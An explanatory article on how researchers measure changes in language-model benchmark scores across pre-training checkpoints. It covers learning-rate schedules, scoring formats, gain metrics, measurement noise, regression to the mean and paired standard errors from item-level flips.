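# Measuring how a language model's capabilities change during pre-training: comparing intermediate checkpoints

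## What a training checkpoint is and how its score is obtained

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A model can have anywhere from a few million weights to hundreds of billions or more. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of setting them. Developers start with random weights, run a very large body of text through the network, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the text that actually comes next.

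During pre-training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so anyone who has it can test it on the same questions as the finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions, called items. The scores of one training run's checkpoints on one benchmark form a trajectory, which developers and researchers read as a record of what the model learned and when.

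### Steps, tokens and seeds

Training text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the actual text for one batch of tokens, then makes one small change to the weights. Multiplying the number of steps by the number of tokens per batch gives the total number of tokens processed. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. Each batch therefore holds 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run processes just under 300 billion.

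Step numbers are not comparable across model families when batch sizes differ. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a batch size of 33,554,432 tokens for its largest model, sixteen times Pythia's. By step 1,000, that model has trained on as many tokens as a Pythia model has by step 16,000, so comparisons between families usually count tokens instead of steps.

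At least two things in a training run are random: the initial weights and the order of the data. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same recipe and different seeds end with different weights, and possibly different scores. Few developers can afford to repeat a large run to measure the difference, but it is feasible with small models. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three kinds of network with six seeds each and kept 73 checkpoints from every run, 1,314 in all.

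Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can return to one when hardware fails or when the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) suddenly jumps, as it sometimes does. The K2 engineers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. While pre-training their largest model, they went back past the latest checkpoint to an earlier one 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. To save storage, they deleted most old checkpoints and kept one roughly every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Resuming a run properly requires both the weights and the optimizer state (running averages that the training program uses to size its updates), while testing requires only the weights.

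### The learning rate

The learning rate scales each change to the weights, and developers vary it on a schedule during training. Nearly all schedules start with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak. Two designs are common after the warm-up.

In a cosine decay the rate falls along a smooth curve for the rest of the run:

rate = floor + ½ × (peak − floor) × (1 + cos(π × p))

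Here p is the fraction of the decay completed, from 0 to 1. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 0.9 billion weights, uses this schedule. Its learning rate warms up to 0.0008 over 3,000 steps, then falls to a tenth of that by step 600,000. Halfway through the decay, it is 0.00044.

The other design holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final stretch. The five larger K2 models use a variant that postpones the decay. The 3.7-billion-parameter model stays at its peak rate until pre-training ends at step 1,100,000. The team then averages the weights of four late checkpoints into one model (checkpoint merging) and trains it further on more carefully chosen text (mid-training). During this stage, the rate warms up again and then falls linearly to a tenth of the peak, all within 55,000 steps.

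A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run is saved after the learning rate has partly decayed, while one from the middle of a constant-rate run is saved at the full rate. This difference matters when comparing their scores.

### Scoring one question

A pre-training checkpoint is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to hold a conversation. Evaluators must therefore phrase each test item so that the answer is a natural continuation. There are two main ways to score the result.

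One is to compare the probabilities of candidate answers, without letting the model write anything. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give a model the words "The keys on the cabinet" and look at the probabilities of the next word. A model that handles English agreement should put more on "are" than on "is". An answer of several tokens takes a little more arithmetic, because the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Evaluators add logarithms instead, which amounts to the same thing:

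log P(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

Multiple-choice benchmarks use this method in two formats. A letter-format prompt lists the options and asks for the letter of the right one. A cloze-format prompt leaves the options out, and the evaluator scores the text of each option as a continuation of the question. The same item looks like this in each:

| | Letter format | Cloze format |
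|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which gas do green plants take in from the air to make sugar? A. oxygen B. carbon dioxide C. nitrogen D. helium. Answer: | Which gas do green plants take in from the air to make sugar? Answer: |
| Continuations compared | A, B, C, D | oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, helium |

Suppose that in letter format a checkpoint gives the correct letter, B, a probability of 0.35 and every other letter less, so it gets the item right. In cloze format the same checkpoint might give "oxygen" 0.05, "carbon" 0.04, and "dioxide" after "carbon" 0.9. The product for "carbon dioxide" is 0.036, which is lower than the probability of "oxygen", so the item counts as wrong. Because each extra token lowers the product, evaluators often divide the log probability by the length of the answer. Per token, "carbon dioxide" then scores about −1.7 against −3.0 for "oxygen", and the item counts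 as right again, even though the model's weights are the same in all three cases.

The second way is to let the model generate text and check it. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia this way on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The prompt held four solved examples followed by the new question, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers. For arithmetic, they asked for sums and products of small numbers and compared the output with the correct result. For programming problems, evaluators run the generated code against tests. When the model's output is sampled randomly, a score based on one attempt per item can vary from run to run, so *K2-Horizon* reports the average of 32 attempts on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

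*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) splits benchmark evaluation into three operations: selecting the items, scoring each one, and aggregating the results. In the simplest case, ordinary accuracy, the evaluator selects every item, scores each as 0 or 1, and takes the mean. Other choices are possible for each operation, and they can change the trajectory even though the checkpoints stay the same. The K2 Team used different evaluation protocols for pre-training and mid-training, and it warns readers not to interpret a jump between the two curves as a gain in performance.

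Accuracy also has to be compared with chance level, the score that random guessing would obtain. Chance level is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and practically zero when the model has to write the answer itself, so a score of 27% on a four-option test may reflect almost no knowledge. *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used four-option exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Small changes in MMLU score between Pythia checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of a change in capability. The same problem arises when models write their own answers and score near zero. Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights rarely got the arithmetic items right at any point in training, even with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt.

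### Public checkpoints

Until 2023, outsiders could do little of this work. Most studies of how language models develop used private models or checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues surveyed the public model families of the time and counted the checkpoints available for every model in each family. They found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. For GPT-2, only the final model was available.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints per run. The first is the untrained network at step 0. Ten more follow at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and from step 1,000 there is one every 1,000 steps until 143,000. The closely spaced early checkpoints let researchers examine the first billion tokens in detail, which is less than half a percent of the run. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained each size twice, once on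 the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each version, all sizes receive the same data in the same order. By step 50,000, for example, the smallest and largest models have trained on identical text, and a researcher can reconstruct exactly which text that was. Later work added nine more seeds for each of the smaller sizes.

Other developers have since released their own series of checkpoints. LLM360, an open-source project, started with Amber in 2023 and later released the K2 models. For the first K2 model, described in *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the project published the sequence of training data that corresponds to each checkpoint. Ai2 has released the OLMo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that every intermediate checkpoint of the third generation is public, from all three stages of base-model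 training.

| Series | Sizes (number of weights) | Public checkpoints | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per run | Older models, still in wide research use |
| Amber (LLM360, 2023) | 7 billion | A series across the run | LLM360 has moved on to K2 |
| K2 (LLM360, from 2024) | 65 billion at first; now 0.9 to 375 billion | 380 for K2-Horizon, later training stages included | K2-Horizon came out in November 2026 |
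| OLMo 1 to 3 (Ai2, from 2024) | 1 to 32 billion | All intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 dates from late 2025 |
| Olmicro (Ai2, 2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 across five models | Released on 30 November 2026 |

Ai2 built Olmicro as a modern counterpart to Pythia, training five model sizes with one recipe and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training. Researchers still use the older series. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Amber and Pythia, but leaves out the Pythia models below 410 million weights because they perform too poorly. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) resumes training a Pythia model from step 50,000 with invented facts mixed into the original text, which is possible only because the data order is public.

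### What people use trajectories for

Much of the demand comes from developers who have to choose training data. They train small models on candidate mixtures of text, compare the scores, and use the best-scoring mixture for the large run. The differences can be small. *K2-Horizon* extrapolates from small models to one with 32 billion weights and predicts that its best and worst mixtures would differ by about two points on a benchmark average. Ettinger and colleagues point out that models small enough to train with little compute may score at chance on some tasks, and that the differences between them are hard to tell from benchmark noise.

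During a long run, a falling score may point to a fault in the data or the training code, even when the training loss looks normal. Later on, a flat trajectory can suggest that further training is no longer worthwhile. Scores also help researchers decide which checkpoint to keep. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues ran two mid-training runs in parallel, merged models, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints.

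Researchers outside the developers' teams more often want to know when in training an ability appears. Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. In most model sizes, the ability appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 950. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so this estimate is only as precise as the checkpoint spacing allows.

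All of these uses assume that a change in the score reflects a change in the model, and that assumption can fail badly. In the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint 20,000 steps into mid-training scored about 28 points lower than the previous one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 15 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training loss showed no corresponding spike. At the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. Someone who compared only two consecutive checkpoints of these three would have reported either a large loss or a large gain in ability, depending on which two they had.

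## Absolute scores and measures of change

Raw accuracy describes a single checkpoint. Measuring learning requires at least two checkpoints, and there are several formulas for turning their scores into a single measure of gain. These formulas can give different answers about which of two models improved more, even when the testing was done correctly.

### From two scores to one figure

Let x be the raw accuracy of the earlier checkpoint and y that of the later one, both between 0 and 1. Let c be chance level, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question.

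| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | items right ÷ items asked | What share of the benchmark does this checkpoint get right? |
| Chance-normalised accuracy | (x − c) ÷ (1 − c) | How far is it along the way from guessing to a perfect result? |
| Change score | y − x | How many more items in every hundred does the later checkpoint get right? |
| Relative gain | (y − x) ÷ x | By what proportion did the number of right answers grow? |
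| Headroom-normalised gain | (y − x) ÷ (1 − x) | By what proportion did the number of errors shrink? |
| Change in log-odds | ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) − ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) | By what factor did the odds of a right answer grow, on a logarithmic scale? |
| Slope per tenfold increase in tokens | slope of the best-fitting line of accuracy against log₁₀(tokens) | How many points does ten times as much training text bring? |

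*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports chance-normalised accuracy because it puts benchmarks with different numbers of options on one scale. A raw 40% becomes 20% on a four-option test and −20% on a two-option test, where guessing alone would give 50%. The normalised score would equal the share of questions a model could answer if it guessed evenly among all the options on the rest. Models rarely guess evenly, because some wrong options are more probable text than others, so it is safer to treat the result as a rescaled score than as an amount of knowledge.

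Suppose that on a four-option benchmark model A rises from 30% to 40% between two checkpoints, and model B from 70% to 78%.

| Measure | A, from raw accuracy | B, from raw accuracy | A, after chance normalisation | B, after chance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later score | 30%, 40% | 70%, 78% | 7%, 20% | 60%, 71% |
| Change score (points) | 10 | 8 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| Relative gain | 33% | 11% | 200% | 18% |
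| Headroom-normalised gain | 14% | 27% | 14% | 27% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.47 |

In raw accuracy, A has the larger change score and relative gain. B has the larger headroom-normalised gain because its errors per hundred items fell by 8 from 30, while A's fell by 10 from 70. The changes in log-odds are nearly equal, since the odds of a right answer grew by a factor of 1.56 for A and 1.52 for B. None of these gains shows that B is far more accurate at both checkpoints, so a report that gives only gains omits the largest difference between the models.

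Headroom-normalised gain is the same before and after chance normalisation. Normalising divides the change score by 1 − c, and it also turns the distance to a perfect score into (1 − x) ÷ (1 − c), so the two divisions cancel:

[(y − x) ÷ (1 − c)] ÷ [(1 − x) ÷ (1 − c)] = (y − x) ÷ (1 − x)

The other measures lack this protection. With normalised accuracy, A's relative gain is 200% instead of 33%, because its starting score is close to zero. A rise in raw accuracy from 26% to 27%, which is one item in a hundred, would count as a doubling. The tie in log-odds also disappears. Anyone reporting either measure therefore needs to state whether they calculated it from raw or normalised accuracy.

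### Headroom and the top of the scale

Physics teachers know headroom-normalised gain as "normalised gain". Hake (1998) popularised it in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, a survey of 62 introductory courses and 6,542 students, from high schools to universities. Hake used it to compare courses whose students knew very different amounts of mechanics at the start. Researchers still dispute whether it makes such comparisons fair. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, argued that the starting score biases the measure, and they recommended Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Coletta and Steinert replied with five examples, including one of Nissen's own, in which the bias disappeared once they accounted for other variables.

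The same ambiguity arises with models. If models with higher starting scores also show larger headroom-normalised gains, the formula may favour them, or a third factor, such as model size, may raise both the starting score and the rate of learning. Comparing models of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

The measure is also asymmetric. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the errors and counts as −100%, while the recovery to 95% counts as +50%. The average of the two is −25%, although the model ended where it began. Averaging over several benchmarks is also a problem. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, distinguishes the gain of the averages from the average of the gains and warns that they can differ quite a bit in small classes. Sets of benchmarks are usually small too. If A and B were one model's results on two benchmarks, its average would rise from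 50% to 59%, a headroom-normalised gain of 18%, but the average of the two separate gains is 20%. With change scores, both calculations give the same result.

Near the top of a benchmark, the choice of measure can determine whether further training seems worthwhile. A model that goes from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% gains 9 points and then 0.9 points, but its error rate falls by nine tenths each time. In a related study, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examine whether models trained on a fixed budget will catch up with models whose developers spend exponentially more each year, if both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, as long as extra computation never lowers the score. The gap can keep growing on log(1/error rate), which has no upper limit.

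Fogelson and colleagues do not think either measure is right in general. In one of their examples, a software engineer checks an AI agent's code at regular intervals and wants a high success rate per interval. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between the models. Another engineer wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks with a tolerable risk of error, and keeps benefiting from the stronger model. For two checkpoints, the change in the logarithm of 1 ÷ error always ranks models in the same order as headroom-normalised gain, because both depend only on the ratio of the later error rate to the earlier one. Someone who cares about reliability over long tasks therefore has a reason to prefer B's progress to A's.

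### Gain per amount of training

The gains so far are not adjusted for the amount of training between the two checkpoints. Suppose A's checkpoints come after 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens, and B's after 500 billion and 1 trillion. A gained 10 points while its tokens increased tenfold, so its slope is 10 points per tenfold increase. B gained 8 points while its tokens doubled. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, so B's slope is 8 ÷ 0.30, or about 27 points per tenfold increase. With more than two checkpoints, researchers fit the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared distances to the scores. A constant slope on this logarithmic scale means that each additional token adds less to the score. At 10 points per tenfold increase, going from 1 trillion to 1.1 trillion tokens adds about 0.4 points.

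Su and colleagues report both final scores and slopes, but their evidence for the two is not equally strong. They took eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year, and sorted 16,239 items by how much the probability of the question and its answer varied among these models. They then tracked accuracy on the high-variation and low-variation items through the checkpoints of six other models on six benchmarks. At the final checkpoints, the models scored higher on the high-variation items in 34 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs. The average lead was 7.3 points of chance-normalised accuracy, though differences in difficulty account for part of it. The lead remained statistically significant when the researchers first averaged the results within each of the four model families.

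The difference in slopes was less clear. Over the second half of the checkpoints, high-variation items gained 2.0 points more per tenfold increase in tokens, but they had the steeper slope in only 26 of the 36 settings, and the difference was not significant across the four families (p = 0.13). In the Pythia and OLMo models, which have very early checkpoints, the two groups scored about the same at the start, so the high-variation items must have gained more at some point, though it is unclear when.

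### Summaries of a whole trajectory

Researchers with dozens of checkpoints often want one number for how steadily the scores rise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, use Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau), which compares every pair of checkpoints. If n is the number of checkpoints and P is the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher, then

τ = 4P ÷ (n(n − 1)) − 1

A τ of 1 means every later checkpoint beat every earlier one, and a value near 0 means the order looks random. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2. For checkpoints from their own pre-training, Wang and colleagues obtained 0.705 on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, so the later checkpoint was better in about 85% of pairs. They obtained 0.248 on MMLU itself, or 62% of pairs, and 0.042 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, or 52%, which is barely above chance. Their formula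 counts a tie as a failure to improve, so a flat trajectory would get −1. Standard variants of τ correct for ties, which are common on small benchmarks.

Hofmann and colleagues measure monotonicity with Spearman's rank correlation instead. It compares each checkpoint's place in training with its place in the ranking of scores. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

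They take the absolute value, so a score that fell steadily throughout training would also count as perfectly monotonic. To measure jumpiness, they use normalised total variation. It adds up all the movements between successive checkpoints, regardless of direction, and divides the total by the net change:

normalised total variation = n ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of |successive changes|) ÷ |last score − first score|

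The lowest possible value is n ÷ (n − 1), for a trajectory that never turns back. Four invented trajectories of five checkpoints each show how these summaries behave:

| Scores (%) | Net gain (points) | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ | Normalised total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0, 30.1, 30.2, 30.3, 30.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 30, 34, 33, 37, 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| 30, 61, 60, 62, 59 | 29 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.59 |
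| 40, 42, 39, 41, 40.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 98.75 |

A tiny but steady rise gets a perfect result on all three measures, although the model has learned almost nothing that the benchmark can detect. The model in the third row doubled its score but gets a poor rank correlation, because it learned early and then levelled off. Rank correlations ignore the size of the gain. Total variation takes size into account, but it becomes very large when the first and last scores are close together, as in the bottom row, and is undefined when they are equal. It also tends to grow with the number of checkpoints, since each one adds another movement, so two runs are comparable only if researchers tested them at similar intervals.

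A rank correlation can also be high even if the score plateaus late in training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Hofmann and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fluctuated around one level for the last 30% of training, while an estimate of ability that weights items by difficulty kept rising. The monotonicity of accuracy over the whole run was still 0.91, because the early rise outweighed the flat end. Computing the correlation separately for the last third of a run would reveal such a plateau.

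### Noise in a difference

Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus some noise, and that the noise at each checkpoint is independent and has standard deviation s. Some of this noise comes from the limited number of items and some from short-lived fluctuations in the weights. If e₁ and e₂ are the noise at the earlier and later checkpoint, then

observed change = true change + e₂ − e₁

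*The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* derives the same equation for people who take a test twice, and notes that subtraction removes their starting ability. The noise in both scores remains. Because the variances of independent errors add, the difference has a variance of s² + s² = 2s² and a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. If s is 1 point and the noise follows a normal distribution, two checkpoints with the same true score will have measured scores more than 2.8 points apart about one time in twenty.

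Comparing the gains of two models involves four noisy scores, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to 2s. In the example above, A's gain exceeds B's by 2 points, which is one standard deviation if s is 1 point. If the true gains were equal, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about one comparison in three.

Noise that two checkpoints share partly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If each score's error has standard deviation s and the two errors have correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is s, the same as for a single score. This is one reason to test both checkpoints on the same items with the same prompt.

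Noise also makes successive differences negatively correlated. With three checkpoints and no true change, the two differences are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. The middle checkpoint's noise appears in both, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s². Each difference has a variance of 2s², so the correlation is −s² ÷ 2s² = −0.5. After an apparent rise of 2 points in such a run, the next change is on average a fall of 1 point. A plot of gains instead of scores will therefore appear to show bursts of learning followed by setbacks, even when the changes are only noise. A single bad checkpoint, like the one in the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model, produces the same pattern on a larger scale.

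More checkpoints can reduce the problem. In a summary of one of his own papers for Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, the statistician John Willett reports that one or two extra rounds of testing can greatly improve the reliability of measured change, and that their spacing matters. For example, a slope fitted to two checkpoints a factor of ten apart in tokens has a standard deviation of 1.41s. Adding a third checkpoint halfway between them on the logarithmic scale does not reduce it. Adding the third checkpoint after another tenfold increase instead halves it to 0.71s, as long as the trend is a straight line over the longer range. With 11 checkpoints evenly spaced over the original interval, it is 0.95s.

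### Regression to the mean

The gain is the later score minus the starting score, so noise in the starting score shifts the gain in the opposite direction. If a model scores low by chance at the first checkpoint, its apparent gain tends to be too large. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which extreme scores tend to be closer to the average when measured again.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if true gains are unrelated to true starting scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true starting scores among the models. For every point by which a model's observed starting score exceeds the average, its expected gain changes by

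−s² ÷ (σ² + s²)

If twenty small models are trained on different mixtures of text, with σ at 3 points and s at 2, the result is −4 ÷ 13, or about −0.31. A model that starts 5 points below average will therefore appear to gain about 1.5 points more than average. A developer who ranks the mixtures by gain will favour those whose first scores were low by chance. The same thing happens when researchers pick a benchmark's weakest subjects at an early checkpoint and find that these improved the most.

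The psychologists Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, warned against selecting people on raw gains for this reason. They preferred to predict each person's later score from all the earlier information and then look for people who did better than predicted. They acknowledged that the part of the gain that the prediction removes usually includes some genuine change.

With checkpoints, a simpler remedy is often to sort models or subjects by their scores at one checkpoint and measure their gains starting from the next. If the noise in the two checkpoints' scores is independent, the spurious advantage of low starters disappears. Su and colleagues went further and used a separate set of models to group their items, so noise in the scores of the checkpoints they were testing could not affect the grouping. Under both approaches, low starters still have a real advantage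 because they have more room to gain points.

### The dispute over reliability

In the theory of mental tests, reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between the people tested. Suppose that two tests have equal spread and reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and that the correlation between people's earlier and later scores is k. The reliability of the difference is then

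(r₁ + r₂ − 2k) ÷ (2 − 2k)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gains is only 0.5. Half of the variation in gains is noise, even though each test ranks people well by how much they know.

Because of problems like this, Cronbach and Furby concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, however refined. They advised researchers testing two treatments against each other to compare the final scores and use the starting scores only as a statistical control. This advice applies well to training runs. If two runs branch off from the same checkpoint, subtracting its score from both doesn't change the difference between them. If they start from different random weights, subtracting the scores of the two untrained networks raises the standard deviation of the comparison from 1.41s to 2s and adds no information about the recipes. Cronbach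 and Furby made an exception for a single group that takes the test twice, because the difference between the two averages is then the best available estimate of the average true change.

Later authors defended gain scores on two grounds. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, attacked the assumption of equal spread, which is exactly the case in which differences look least reliable. Let λ be the earlier standard deviation divided by the later one. The general formula is

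(λr₁ + r₂ ÷ λ − 2k) ÷ (λ + 1 ÷ λ − 2k)

If earlier scores have a reliability of 0.8 and later scores 0.9, and the two correlate at 0.7, the reliability of their difference is 0.50 when the spreads are equal and 0.73 when the later spread is twice the earlier one. Unequal spread is common in teaching experiments because most students know little about the subject beforehand. It is also plausible in a set of training runs, where scores cluster near chance early on and spread out later.

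The other defence was to question whether reliability matters at all. Collins (1996), in *Is reliability obsolete?*, doubted that the traditional concept was relevant to measuring change. In reply, Williams and Zimmerman, in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, agreed that reliability does not capture precision. If six people all make the same true gain and the test has only a minute error, the gains are extremely precise, but their reliability is zero because there are no true differences between the people. *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, by Overall, argued that low reliability should therefore not be a worry when testing whether a treatment caused a change.

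Which side is right depends on what the gains are used for. If eight runs of one recipe with different seeds all rise from about 40% to about 50%, the gains are excellent evidence that this stretch of training raised the score by about 10 points, but they are nearly worthless for measuring which seed learned most. A developer choosing between data mixtures needs to rank the gains, so the old objection applies in full. *The reliability paradox* describes the same conflict in psychology, where experimenters favour tasks that affect everyone alike, and such tasks are poor at telling people apart. Likewise, a benchmark on which every model improves by the same amount is good for showing that training works but poor for choosing between recipes.

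The dispute has narrowed since then. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, accepts that difference scores can be reliable, but argues that they lose reliability when the test is stable, the occasions are closely spaced and the true change is modest. Neighbouring checkpoints late in a run meet all three conditions. Mohiyeddini recommends measuring on more than two occasions and fitting a separate slope to each phase. The standard two-phase version of the full statistical model requires at least 100 test-takers, and few sets of training runs are that large. But fitting one slope before learning-rate decay and another during it requires only enough checkpoints in each phase.

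Even a well-fitted slope tracks growth in one ability only if the test measures the same thing throughout, and Cronbach and Furby doubted that this holds for people. When people practise a coordination task, their early scores depend largely on how quickly they understand the instructions, and their later scores on motor skill. A benchmark may likewise measure different abilities at a score of 30% than at 70%. If so, equal gains at the two levels would not represent equal growth in one ability.

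## Changes on individual questions

A benchmark score records how many items a checkpoint gets right, but not which ones. Two checkpoints with the same accuracy may disagree on many items, and a small gain may occur when the later checkpoint gets many new items right but loses nearly as many. Researchers who keep each checkpoint's answer to every item can count the changes in each direction. These counts also give a smaller and more accurate estimate of the error in the score change than the two accuracies alone.

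### Counting flips

Suppose a checkpoint gets 466 of 1,165 items (40%) right. At a later checkpoint, 90 of the wrong answers have turned right and 60 of the right answers have turned wrong.

| | Right later | Wrong later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right earlier | 406 | 60 | 466 |
| Wrong earlier | 90 | 609 | 699 |
| Total | 496 | 669 | 1,165 |

The 406 items that both checkpoints get right count equally in both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Let b be the number of wrong-to-right flips, c the number of right-to-wrong flips, and N the number of items. Then

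change score = (b − c) ÷ N

Here that is 30 ÷ 1,165, or 2.6 points. The two accuracies determine b − c, but not b or c individually. Gaining 30 items and losing none would give the same 2.6 points, as would gaining 330 and losing 300.

Papers differ in how they express the losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) divides them by the total number of items, which gives 5.2% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the number of items the older model got right, which gives a "negative flip rate" of 12.9%. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) follows each item throughout training and records a "forgetting event" each time a right answer turns wrong. The number of forgetting events tends to rise with the number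 of checkpoints tested.

Models often start getting many questions right and many others wrong while their average score barely changes. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that average scores stayed flat or rose when models continued pre-training. Yet even the models that adapted most readily then got wrong 9% to 16% of the true/false items about earlier events that they had previously answered correctly.

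Some flips don't reflect learning or forgetting. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared two sizes of BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On 7% of items, only the larger model was right, and on 4.5%, only the smaller one was. But two copies of the smaller model fine-tuned with different random seeds also disagreed on 8% of items, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. Changing the prompt can cause flips even when the model stays the same. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the score on a 49-item legal test changed by only one item after a prompt change, although 13 to 17 items flipped.

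### The standard error of a change score

The standard error of a change score is how much the score would typically vary if the benchmark contained a different set of N items of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states the underlying assumption that the items are a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and that the aim is to measure the skill behind them.

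To calculate it, give each item +1 if it was gained, −1 if it was lost and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the change score, and the mean of their squares is (b + c) ÷ N. Their variance is therefore (b + c) ÷ N − ((b − c) ÷ N)². Dividing by N and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ N) ÷ N

In the example, the standard error is √(150 − 0.8) ÷ 1,165, or 1.05 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from 0.5 to 4.6 points.

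An analyst who has only the two accuracies might treat the checkpoints as if each had answered a separate sample of 1,165 questions. Each score then has a variance of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ 1,165. Near 40% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points and the interval runs from −1.4 to 6.6, so the gain no longer looks distinguishable from zero. The paired error is smaller because the same questions tend to be hard for both checkpoints. In the table above, the two sets of right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.74, so most of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out in the difference.

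*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, for reports that omit item-level results. On many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of a single model's score, which would be 1.4 points here. The rule may overstate the error for two checkpoints of one run, because many of those pairs were different models and the checkpoints may well agree more closely.

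McNemar's exact test gives a similar result using only the flips, without the 1,015 items on which the checkpoints agree. If gains and losses are equally likely, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would then occur about once in 50 times. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one.

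The net gain has to exceed about 2√(b + c) items to be significant at the 5% level, so a comparison with more flips needs a larger gain. The threshold is about 24 items (2.1 points on this benchmark) with 150 flips and 48 items (4.1 points) with 600. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme case from WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank. Two models disagreed on 241 items, but their totals differed by only one. Detecting that difference would take around 2.4 million items, so the paper considers it far too small for the benchmark to resolve.

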